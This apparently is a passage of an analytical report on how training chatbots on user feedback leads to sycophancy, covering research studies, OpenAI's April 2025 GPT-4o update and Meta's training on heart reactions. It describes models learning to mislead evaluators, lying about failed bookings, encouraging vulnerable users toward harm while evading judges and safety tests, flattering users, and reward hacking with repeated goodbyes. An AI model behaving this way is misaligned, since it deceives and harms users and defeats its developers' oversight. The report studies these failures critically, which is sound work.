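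| Task and source of the reward | Change in evaluators' approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements without a time limit | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were actually correct barely rose. The last two columns count only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of questions.

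Carelessness doesn't explain the result either, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, against 540). The outputs had changed in ways that made ordinary checks fail. Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and some included made-up statistics that the evaluators found convincing. Wrong programs became harder to follow, so students relied on their own tests, and some of these programs passed every test a student wrote.

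Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models got better at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often when their answers were wrong. The problem therefore lay in the reward, which the developer chooses. But a developer can't always reward correctness, because most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key.

The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The evaluators also judged one output at a time, and seeing a second answer beside it might have exposed some of the errors. But they were paid for accuracy and had at least three minutes. Wen and colleagues note that companies often gather feedback from anonymous people who spend about a minute on it.

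### Advice that flatters

Some questions have no answer key because they concern the user's own life. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, respond to requests for personal advice. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

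Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to flatter or criticise them. Participants who got flattering replies rated themselves 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right in the three experiments. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, with the smallest effects in the live conversations.

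Participants still preferred the flattering replies, rating their quality about 9 to 15% higher and saying they were more likely to come back for similar advice. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery affected them just as much. A general distrust of chatbots is therefore little protection against flattery, and a high rating is poor evidence that the advice served the person who rated it.

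These were ratings on a scale, and each participant saw only one kind of reply. The study therefore can't show whether someone who saw a critical reply next to a flattering one would notice the flattery or be even more likely to choose it. It also measured what people intended to do shortly afterwards, not what happened to their relationships. In the live conversations, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict. Some of those participants may have been in the right, and losing the urge to apologise would have done them no obvious harm.

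In a letter to *Science* quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), the biologist Shaoshuai Meng questions the use of popular online comments and expert replies as the human standard for comparison. Cheng and colleagues concede in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that any single standard is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants and expect different amounts of agreement from each. This weakens the claim that chatbots flatter 49% too much, but it doesn't affect the experiments, which compared flattering replies with critical ones.

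In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise research on sycophancy for not examining how people perceive the answers. In the *Science* experiments, many participants took what the researchers call flattery for impartial advice, which partly addresses this criticism.

### A model that singles out vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers. Another language model played the users, following the researchers' descriptions of what each would like. After each round of conversations, the researchers used a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to train the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new model. They mostly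 used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the users seeing it. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapist-like chatbot that they wanted to do something destructive, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them.

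The researchers then changed the therapy users so that only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The background descriptions of that 2% suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave them harmful encouragement and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not say outright that the users were gullible, as long as something set them apart. Giving each group what it likes earns the highest total reward. A developer would not see the problem in the average rating, because the vulnerable users are satisfied too.

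Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix in safety data, including comparisons from Anthropic's workers. Even at as much as 75% of the training data, this did little to stop the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which a developer could easily have taken as a sign of success.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one in which this judge scored harm on a five-point scale and another that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the judge was less likely to detect.

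Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reliably reveal the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original. These tests contain few of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

The simulation's obvious weakness is that the researchers decided how their users would react, so the experiment shows what training can do with such users but not how many of them exist. Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. They also found similar behaviour in other small models, up to 27 billion parameters, which makes a quirk of one model less likely but doesn't show how current systems behave. A later section describes Meta's live tests with heart reactions, which involved real users.

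The experiment also suggests that feedback from users can teach a model to target particular kinds of people, which feedback from most paid raters can't. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. But a user's own messages can show that the user is lonely, gullible or angry. The developer decides which kind of feedback to train on.

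### Clicks without a preference

All of these results assume that people want the answer they reward. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues doubt this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). They draw on decades of survey research, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They think people usually have real preferences when one answer is clearly better, but are less sure about questions of value, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

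Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on two sets of ratings, both on a 100-point scale rather than pairwise comparisons. In the first, PRISM, they looked for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. In about 20% of these pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 conflicting ratings of exactly the same exchange and judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of them and seemed to have made one up on the spot in another 32%. These last two percentages apply only to ratings already known to conflict, and they depend on the researchers' own reading of each case.

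The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, although this figure comes from only three pairs of requests.

These errors did not look random, so they might not cancel out even with many raters. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. So a developer that keeps everyone's ratings could end up with a more permissive model than one that removes inconsistent raters.

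The filtered verdict is not necessarily correct. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 will look very consistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They do show that inattention is unlikely to fully explain the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

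If they are right about questions of value, a company can't defend a model's behaviour simply by saying that users chose it. Some of those users may have had no view until the company asked. The forum users who clicked an answer at random, or because they couldn't see how to skip, are an extreme case.

### What feedback gets right

People's feedback is still useful. The workers in Anthropic's data rewarded truthful answers, and crowd-workers usually rejected a persuasive falsehood even when they couldn't look it up. In the simulation, the users who gave sensible feedback got sensible advice. Users also know things that raters don't, such as whether the code ran, and OpenAI used users' reports of factual errors when it trained GPT-4.

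Even an imperfect reward model trained partly on human choices can reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to agree with users, then used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of its 4,096 answers to each misconception. This produced truthful answers more often than picking at random would have. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge choosing from the same answers.

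Feedback seems to work best on faults that people can see at the time. Users can reject an answer that is plainly wrong, but they can't reject one for an error hidden in a plausible argument or a booking that failed without their knowledge. None of these experiments measured how often feedback from live users uncovers real faults, so they don't show whether a company would do better without it, but they do give a company good reason not to rely on it alone.

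### What a developer can foresee

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment wanted to be right but were still misled, and many of Cheng and colleagues' participants mistook flattery for fairness. People like these can reward an answer that harms them without being able to tell, so it would be harder to blame them for what a model learns as a result than to blame someone who deliberately rewards harmful answers.

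Developers have had more warning. Sharma and colleagues, all at Anthropic, published their results in October 2023 and named the OpenAI and Meta models they had tested. Two more of these papers followed in 2024, before OpenAI's update of April 2025. Cheng, Lee and colleagues released two of their three experiments in October 2025, five months before the article appeared in *Science*. In the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on users' preferences. The letter dates from July 2026, so it can't show what anyone knew in 2023, but the earlier papers can. By the end of 2024, a developer that trained on users' reactions could reasonably foresee that its model might become more flattering or misleading.

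Foreseeing a risk is easier than finding the fault in a particular model. Sharma and colleagues' results were mixed, so a developer could not be sure that sycophancy would increase. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few answers by hand can be fooled like anyone else, and Williams and colleagues found that standard tests can miss the worst behaviour. A company might run those tests, find nothing and sincerely believe its model is safe.

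That belief is a weaker excuse once the limits of the tests are public. Williams and colleagues recommend examining answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, especially those that a judge has flagged. Only the organisation that trained the model can do this properly. A deployer that rents the model usually can't, and a user can't do it at all. Users could read the same papers and learn that chatbots tend to flatter, but they couldn't tell from that whether the answer on the screen is flattery.

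## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Eighteen months after Sharma and colleagues published their results, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company published a short explanation on 29 April 2025 and a longer one on 2 May, in which it describes how it used users' ratings in training and why it released the update.

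### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began sending the update to users on 24 April and finished the next day. In the release note, reprinted in BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* (2025), OpenAI promised better memory, better problem-solving and "subtle changes to the way it responds". The note did not mention users' ratings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

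Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The example comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also describes more worrying behaviour, saying that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

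Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to correct the model's behavior by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

That version was also too flattering. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on Sunday that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of them was the March version that OpenAI restored. The company did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a model that Altman had just criticised.

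### How the ratings entered training

The update combined changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which apply to a single answer rather than a choice between two. OpenAI writes that this signal is often useful, but believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check.

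Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it individually. An invented example shows how such changes can together make a model flattering. The honest answer's total score starts 0.3 above the flattering answer's, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the honest answer 95% of the time before any change and 86% after any one of them. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.06 higher, and the model gives the honest answer only 35% of the time. A developer that tests the changes one at a time would see only a modest decline in honesty, and might accept it in return for better memory or fresher information.

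OpenAI mentions users' side-by-side choices only as one of the measures in its A/B tests. By that account, the choices helped OpenAI decide whether to release the model to the public, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped train it.

The Wall Street Journal's reporting suggests that such choices also shaped GPT-4o directly. According to people involved in the training, researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the users' preferences (*Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, 2026, republished by Mint). OpenAI called the approach "local user preference optimization" internally, according to an earlier Journal article that the blogger ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals showed little improvement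 on internal tests of science or reasoning.

These reports concern GPT-4o in general, so they don't show that users' choices between two answers caused the fault in the April update. But if the reports are right, a ChatGPT user who picked one of two answers in that period may well have been producing training data.

### The decision to release

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful of the best on users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH also did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are run without live users.

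The favourable A/B results were weaker evidence than they seemed. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were both a training signal and one of the test measures, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups would tend to do well on the test. Measuring return visits doesn't solve the problem either, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were also more willing to return to a flattering chatbot.

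An average can also hide harm to a few people, as it did in Williams and colleagues' simulation. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so such a test was already feasible.

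Accounts differ on how definite the warning from inside the company was. OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off" and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. According to the New York Times's sources, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate the user and prolong the conversation, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

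The difference between the two accounts affects what OpenAI can be said to have known. A specific fault that it had already told its models to avoid would have been harder to dismiss than a vague unease, which gives a company little to act on. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion was separate from the formal testing, and the newspaper relies partly on anonymous employees. But even by OpenAI's account, its most experienced testers had given it a reason to look again before launching.

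OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and now calls this "the wrong call". It writes that user feedback is critical to its decisions, but that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". In Porter and colleagues' terms, OpenAI accepts a duty that comes with its role and admits that it failed in that duty. It does not admit legal liability. The admission is also fairly narrow, because interpreting feedback correctly is different from deciding whether to train on it at all.

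### What OpenAI admitted and what it only suspected

OpenAI states as fact that it added the thumbs signal, had no release test for sycophancy, launched despite its testers' doubts and told users too little about the update. It is more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that the combined changes "may have played a part", and it says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

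The earlier explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), attributed the fault to too much focus on "short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that teams who examined what went into HH found OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. All three accounts point towards user feedback, but none says how much of the flattery it caused.

Measuring the thumbs signal's effect would require training the same model without it and comparing the two. Only OpenAI could do this, and it reported no such comparison in either of its explanations. Outsiders also can't see the weights, the A/B results or what the primary reward signal consisted of. It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs was. In April, OpenAI described it as part of how it normally teaches its models, but in May it called the signal an addition.

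### What each party could have changed

The users whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings went into training had rated one answer at a time. OpenAI did not say in the release note that these ratings had become a separate reward signal, and by then the model was already out. A single user who withheld a rating would have changed nothing. Users had much more influence collectively after the launch, when their public complaints helped get the update withdrawn within three days.

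Users in the A/B test contributed to the release by liking the model, which OpenAI gave as its reason for launching. But they reported their own experience, presumably honestly, and had no way to know that the company would let their reactions outweigh its testers' doubts. OpenAI could have asked a different question, run the test for longer or given the result less weight.

OpenAI says that people wrote some of the example answers used in training, but it does not say whether paid raters' judgements supplied the primary reward signal. If they did, the raters' work had helped restrain the flattery, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened its influence.

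The Model Behavior team acted as it should have, but it could not stop the launch, and there was no separate deployer that could have refused the finished model. OpenAI chose the signals and their weights, had discussed the risk of sycophancy "for a while", and could have delayed the update without much harm to anyone but itself. It also had more knowledge and control than everyone else combined. It is not publicly known who at OpenAI made the final decision.

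### Promises and later practice

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch, test for sycophancy before release, give testers' impressions more weight, and announce even subtle changes. It also said it would let volunteers try a model before release in some cases. In its earlier explanation in April, it had promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

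OpenAI has kept the last of these promises. In a January notice, OpenAI (2026) lists a choice of base styles, such as "Friendly", and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. There is also some evidence that it has kept its promise about announcements. TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé "trop robotique"* (2026) reports that in March the company announced a small change of tone in GPT-5.3 Instant, which reduced endings designed to tease the user into continuing. OpenAI now also publishes a figure for sycophancy, so it evidently measures it, but the figure doesn't show whether a bad result would stop a launch.

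The promise about long-term satisfaction is the hardest to assess, partly because satisfaction is easy to confuse with use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Whether users return each day is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but HH had also done well on it.

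OpenAI remained interested in using users' reactions as training data. According to the earlier Journal article, which the blogger Low (2025) reproduces in part, Altman thought the company had mitigated the worst aspects of the approach and could now benefit from it. Someone who had worked on GPT-4o described its effect on daily use as a "wow" bump.

### Is ChatGPT less sycophantic now?

The evidence mostly points to improvement, though the tests measure different things. The table combines results from Hill and Valentino-DeVries with those in a Digital Trends summary of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report.

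| Tested by | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Sycophancy down by more than two-thirds from the previous default model |
| Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists | GPT-5 | Better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems, but missed harmful patterns in long conversations |
| An MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI | GPT-5 | Much better in simulated mental-health crises, less so when users felt addicted to chatbots |
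| City University of New York and King's College London | GPT-5.2 | Substantially safer than GPT-4o |
| Transluce, a non-profit AI lab | GPT-5.6 Sol | Less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence |

Only the first row measures sycophancy itself, and OpenAI made that measurement. The outside researchers looked mainly at people in distress, where flattery does the most damage, but a model could improve there and still praise mediocre business plans.

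A journalist's informal test from September 2026 suggests that milder forms persist. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, the writer told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and more connected, and it agreed "with part of that". When she said the opposite in a new conversation, it replied "Broadly, yes". One attempt at each prompt proves little, since the same prompt can produce different answers. None of these tests shows whether the improvement came from a different use of feedback or from other changes in training.

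### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After strong protests from users, it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, although business and education customers kept access to it in custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

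OpenAI said publicly that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered what people had valued in it. That percentage is less informative than it seems, because only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a sub-menu for each new chat. For a company with 800 million weekly users, 0.1% is still about 800,000 people, according to a TechCrunch article relayed by the Greek site Liberal.gr (2026).

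People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. This reason is not in the public notice. By then the company faced a series of lawsuits over GPT-4o.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, called removing GPT-4o "evil". He told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents.

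Two studies examine what the protesters wrote on X under the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user had treated the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. Others objected mainly to losing the choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to".

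*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026. In about 40% of the posts clear enough to analyse, users gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes to it. They cited trust and their relationship with the model in 37% of these posts, its style and the quality of its answers in 31%, users' rights in 29% and the lack of an equivalent alternative in 28%. A post could count under two headings.

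Both studies describe committed protesters, not GPT-4o's users in general. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and the accounts Wu studied averaged about ten posts each, so the most active people count several times. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts.

### "Users wanted it"

The protests look like a good defence for a company accused of training a model to please users. People argued for GPT-4o over several months, gave reasons and in some cases paid to keep it. This is much better evidence of a real preference than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or a hurried choice between two answers, and it doesn't fit Ghafouri and colleagues' account of opinions made up on the spot.

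It is less clear what the preference was for. Someone can want a warm tone, a familiar collaborator or a say in the decision without wanting a model that agrees with their mistakes. Users also disagreed about HH. Those in the A/B test liked it, while the most vocal users hated it as soon as it came out.

Training may also have produced some of the attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of psychological safety across GPT models, cites a researcher who regards the attachment as a safety concern, because a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. It is somewhat circular to train a model on what people like and then cite their liking as the reason to keep it. But this isn't grounds for dismissing every protester, because people also grow attached to things that are good for them, and someone who had built a business around GPT-4o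 suffered a real loss when it disappeared.

The defence works better for some of OpenAI's decisions than for others. In April 2025 the company changed the default model for everyone, and nothing in its release note hinted at the risk. The later protests can't justify that change, because people who want a model for themselves can't accept its risks on behalf of others. Offering GPT-4o to paying adults who deliberately selected it is easier to defend, provided they knew what was wrong with it. Even then, people whose delusions the model had encouraged might have been especially keen to select it, so the company still had a duty to look for such cases and act on them.

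## Meta's training on users' heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta compare three versions of a model for their chatbot, Meta AI. The versions differed only in the weight given to users' heart reactions. The researchers tested all three on the public and reported the weights and results, which companies rarely do. OpenAI, for example, never published a comparison between its April update and the same model trained without users' ratings.

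Han and colleagues use hearts to learn from ordinary users directly, because paid raters follow guidelines that researchers write. A model trained on the raters' judgements learns what researchers think users want, and users may have other priorities. The criticism is reasonable, and OpenAI's researchers had already admitted that their contractors could only infer what a prompt's writer wanted. But people who give hearts may not represent users either. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, and a few enthusiastic users could have supplied many of them. The hearts were also concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing.

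### Why Meta chose the heart

A user gives a heart by pressing and holding on a message and picking the emoji, as they might with a friend's message. This rates a single answer. Han and colleagues also considered the thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They wanted a reaction that was clearly positive or negative, common enough to train on and connected with long-term satisfaction, though they admit that the choice of a signal often begins with "vibes".

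To check whether hearts were connected with satisfaction, the researchers looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose first-day rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it can't show that hearts, or the answers that received them, made anyone return. People who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

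The effect is also small. For someone with a 50% chance of returning, 8% higher odds means a chance of about 52%. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts.

When return visits are treated as evidence of satisfaction, it is hard to distinguish pleasing users from keeping them coming back. A Meta spokesperson told the newsletter Platformer that the company had written Meta AI's system prompt to make conversations "enjoyable and interesting", rather than to drive engagement. Platformer's *The AIs are trying too hard to be your friend* asks whether there is a difference. The spokesperson was talking about the prompt, not training, but the question applies equally to Meta's choice of heart reactions as a training signal.

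### From hearts to a reward model

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on one million examples from real conversations. Each example included an answer, the user's latest message and up to ten turns of the conversation. About 100,000 of the answers had received a heart, a far higher share than in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included more of them. The reward model learned to estimate how likely an answer was to get a heart.

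Meta counted an answer without a heart as a negative example. But almost no answers get hearts, even good ones, so the label often reflected a user's habits instead of their opinion. Even so, the reward model was good at the narrow task of predicting hearts. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts when Meta tested those versions on users.

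Meta trained the other two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, on paid raters' pairwise comparisons. It therefore still relied on the people whose judgement the paper questions, partly to limit the effect of the hearts.

Han and colleagues also tested whether ratings of single answers can teach a model to choose between two. They took Anthropic's comparisons, randomly discarded one answer from each pair and labelled the other good or bad according to whether the worker had chosen it. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at predicting workers' choices than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. This result is a good reason to consider hearts and pairwise comparisons together, but it doesn't show that hearts are as informative, because the labels came from people who had compared two answers. A heart may depend more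 on the user's mood or the end of a pleasant chat than on the answer itself.

### Three weights and three models

All three versions started from the same 70-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama 3 family. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Each reward had its own set of prompts, and a penalty limited how far the model could move from its starting point.

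Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts. The table combines the heart results from this live test with the researchers' other measurements.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
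| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because only the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores matters. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. These conversions are rough because they use average scores, but they suggest a noticeable loss for the aggressive version and a slight one for the moderate version.

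Safety violations rose by about one for every 70 test prompts in both versions, so tripling the weight on hearts made no further difference to safety on this test. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts increased by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Their figures don't support this for the aggressive version, and they acknowledge later in the paper that some trade-off is unavoidable.

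The live result is also less certain for the moderate version. In a million answers, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The researchers' 95% confidence intervals for the gain are about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive version. They calculated these as if every prompt were independent, but one user can send many prompts and may give hearts freely. The uncertainty is probably greater, so the moderate version's gain might not remain statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for this.

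### "Bye! Sending Love!"

People often gave a heart to the last message of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The model learned to say goodbye more often, including when nobody was leaving. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said "Bye!" and wished them well, and it did the same after each further message.

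Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But compared with the baseline, the moderate version used "bye" nearly three times as often, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example from the moderate version, a user greets the chatbot partway through a conversation, and the model replies that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. The researchers themselves call this reply "reward-hacky". They therefore relied partly on judgement to decide where harmless friendliness became reward hacking.

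At the reported rates, a million answers from the aggressive version would include about 20,800 more with the word "bye" than the baseline, but earn only 280 more hearts. Many of those goodbyes would have been appropriate, but far more people received the new behaviour than rewarded it.

The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give a refusal a heart. The researchers tried to filter out the examples responsible, but this barely helped, so they left the data mostly unchanged and relied on the safety reward to compensate. The rise in safety violations suggests that it didn't fully compensate.

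Otherwise, the answers changed mainly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. People in these conversations may be lonely or upset, and a heart shows only that the user liked a message at the time. The paper reports results by type of conversation but not by type of user, so readers can't tell whether the model treated vulnerable people differently, as a model did in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

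Han and colleagues had found that their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and considered it useful mainly for tone or style. A change of tone can also affect accuracy, as researchers at Oxford describe in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). Most models they asked confirmed that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one responded as though it might help. The Oxford researchers trained for warmth on purpose and didn't use hearts, so their results may not carry over to Meta's model. Han and colleagues list no measurements of accuracy or sycophancy for their three versions, so it remains an open question whether training on hearts had a similar effect.

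### Who determined the result

Meta's researchers trained three versions of the model, using the same users' hearts but giving them a different weight each time. At a weight of 0, the hearts had no effect on training. At 0.1, they made the model more cheerful and slightly less helpful, and at 0.3 it sometimes said goodbye over and over. The differences came from the weight the researchers chose, not from anything the users did, and the researchers could choose another weight without collecting new hearts. Each run took one or two days on 256 Nvidia H100 processors.

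One can reply that users still determined the direction of the change. Nobody at Meta wanted the chatbot to keep saying goodbye. If people had given hearts to answers that corrected their mistakes, the same weights might have produced a more critical model. Han and colleagues note that users, not researchers, define this reward, which makes its effects difficult to interpret. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, takes a similar view of products in general. In his interview with Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg*, he argues that people "know what's valuable in their lives", and that a designer who disagrees with them is usually wrong.

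The reply is right that users' reactions helped produce the cheerful tone and the goodbyes. The weight alone would have produced neither. But Meta also influenced the direction when it chose which reaction to reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), by another group at Meta, describes experiments with several kinds of user behaviour during the development of the company's AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One was whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. Rewarding that would encourage a model to keep a conversation going, whereas rewarding hearts taught Meta AI to end it. The same person might give a heart to a farewell one day and keep chatting on another, and the developer decides which behaviour to reward.

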